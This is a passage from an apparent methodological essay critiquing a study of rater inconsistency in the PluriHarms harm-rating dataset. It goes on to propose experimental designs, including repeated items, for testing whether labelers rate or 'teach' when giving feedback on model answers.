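For a second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms*, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). People rated the requests, not a model's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent but differently worded. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the same person rated the two requests more than 30 points apart.

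Two of these pairs show different problems. For a pair about finding security flaws in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48 and 49. The individual differences mostly cancelled out, as random errors would. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, so averaging over more raters wouldn't remove the difference. But one version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximizing power output. Some people may have read the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering, in which case they were rating different requests.

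In both pairs, the wording of the item changed while the question stayed the same. The researchers also surveyed 15 people and wrote two versions of a question about chatbot replies, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" That comparison would be more relevant to the wording of preference questions, but they report no separate result for it.

### Who counts as an inconsistent rater?

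Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests in *PluriHarms*. If so, unstable answers could strongly affect what a model learns to refuse. The result depends on how they identified those raters.

They used three language models to sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept a label only if all three agreed. For each person who had rated at least five requests on a theme, they calculated

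inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings on the theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as in a random set of requests. A ratio near 0 means the person gave everything on the theme a similar rating.

But a careful rater may have good reason to rate requests on the same theme very differently, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from harmless to harmful. Suppose five privacy requests deserve ratings of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. One person gives exactly those ratings, which have a variance of 800. Another person gives all five a 90, so her ratings have a variance of 0. If a random set of either person's ratings would have a variance of 800, the first person's ratio is 1 and the second's is 0. By this measure, the second person is perfectly consistent, although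 she missed every difference between the requests.

She also gives higher ratings, which could help explain another finding. The more consistent half of raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters are more permissive. It could instead mean that some people judge by topic and give anything on an alarming topic a high rating.

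The 18.6% figure also doesn't match the detailed results. The researchers split the raters at the median for consistency, so removing the less consistent ones removed about half. They then simulated panels of five people and classified a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of the more consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11 (7.3%). The published figure may be the sum of these two percentages. Removing the less consistent raters apparently changed 11.3% of the verdicts.

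Some of those verdicts would probably have changed if the researchers had removed half of the raters at random, because a small change in the panel can change the result of a close vote. Close votes were more likely than usual, since Li and colleagues aimed for about 64% of the requests to be near the middle of their harm scale. Without a comparison with random halves, it isn't clear how many of the 17 changes were related to inconsistency.

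This analysis shows that the choice of raters can matter, but it is only weak evidence that answers are unstable and gives no evidence about the effect of being asked to teach. Scoring the same item twice is a better test of stability. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody knows yet whether filtering or weighting labels by their measures would produce a better reward model.

### Testing teaching with written answers

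None of these studies asked one group to rate a set of model answers and another group to teach with the same answers. In the ultimatum-game studies, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite as evidence of teaching, nobody compared written answers. The evidence on written answers is therefore mainly about different questions and unstable scores.

An experimenter could run the isolating design described earlier with pairs like the two answers about the bridge. The rating and teaching groups would need the same guidelines, which shouldn't include a rule about guessing, because people could follow that rule regardless of what they wanted the model to learn. A second version could add a rule against guessing to test how much it reduces any difference between the groups' labels.

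Some of the pairs should appear twice, so that the experimenter can estimate how many answers are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, at least 20 items apart. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling job. Suppose a share u of labels are coin tosses and all the others are stable. People will then give the same label again with probability

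1 − u/2.

If labelers give the same answer to a repeated question 85% of the time, about 30% of their labels are random. A 10-point difference due to teaching among the stable labels would then appear as 7 points overall, and the experiment would need about twice as many labels to detect it, since 1/0.7² is about 2.

Someone who is teaching might also change her label on purpose. If she thinks the model has stopped guessing since she first saw the bridge question, she may decide that the lesson is no longer needed and choose the correct year. A filter that removes people who contradict themselves would remove her too. To distinguish her from someone with no settled preference, the experimenter could tell half of each group, before the repeated pairs appear, that the model has improved. People with no settled preference should change their labels about equally often in both directions, whatever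 they hear about the model. Deliberate changes by people who are teaching should mostly go towards the more useful answer, and should occur mainly among those told that the model has improved.
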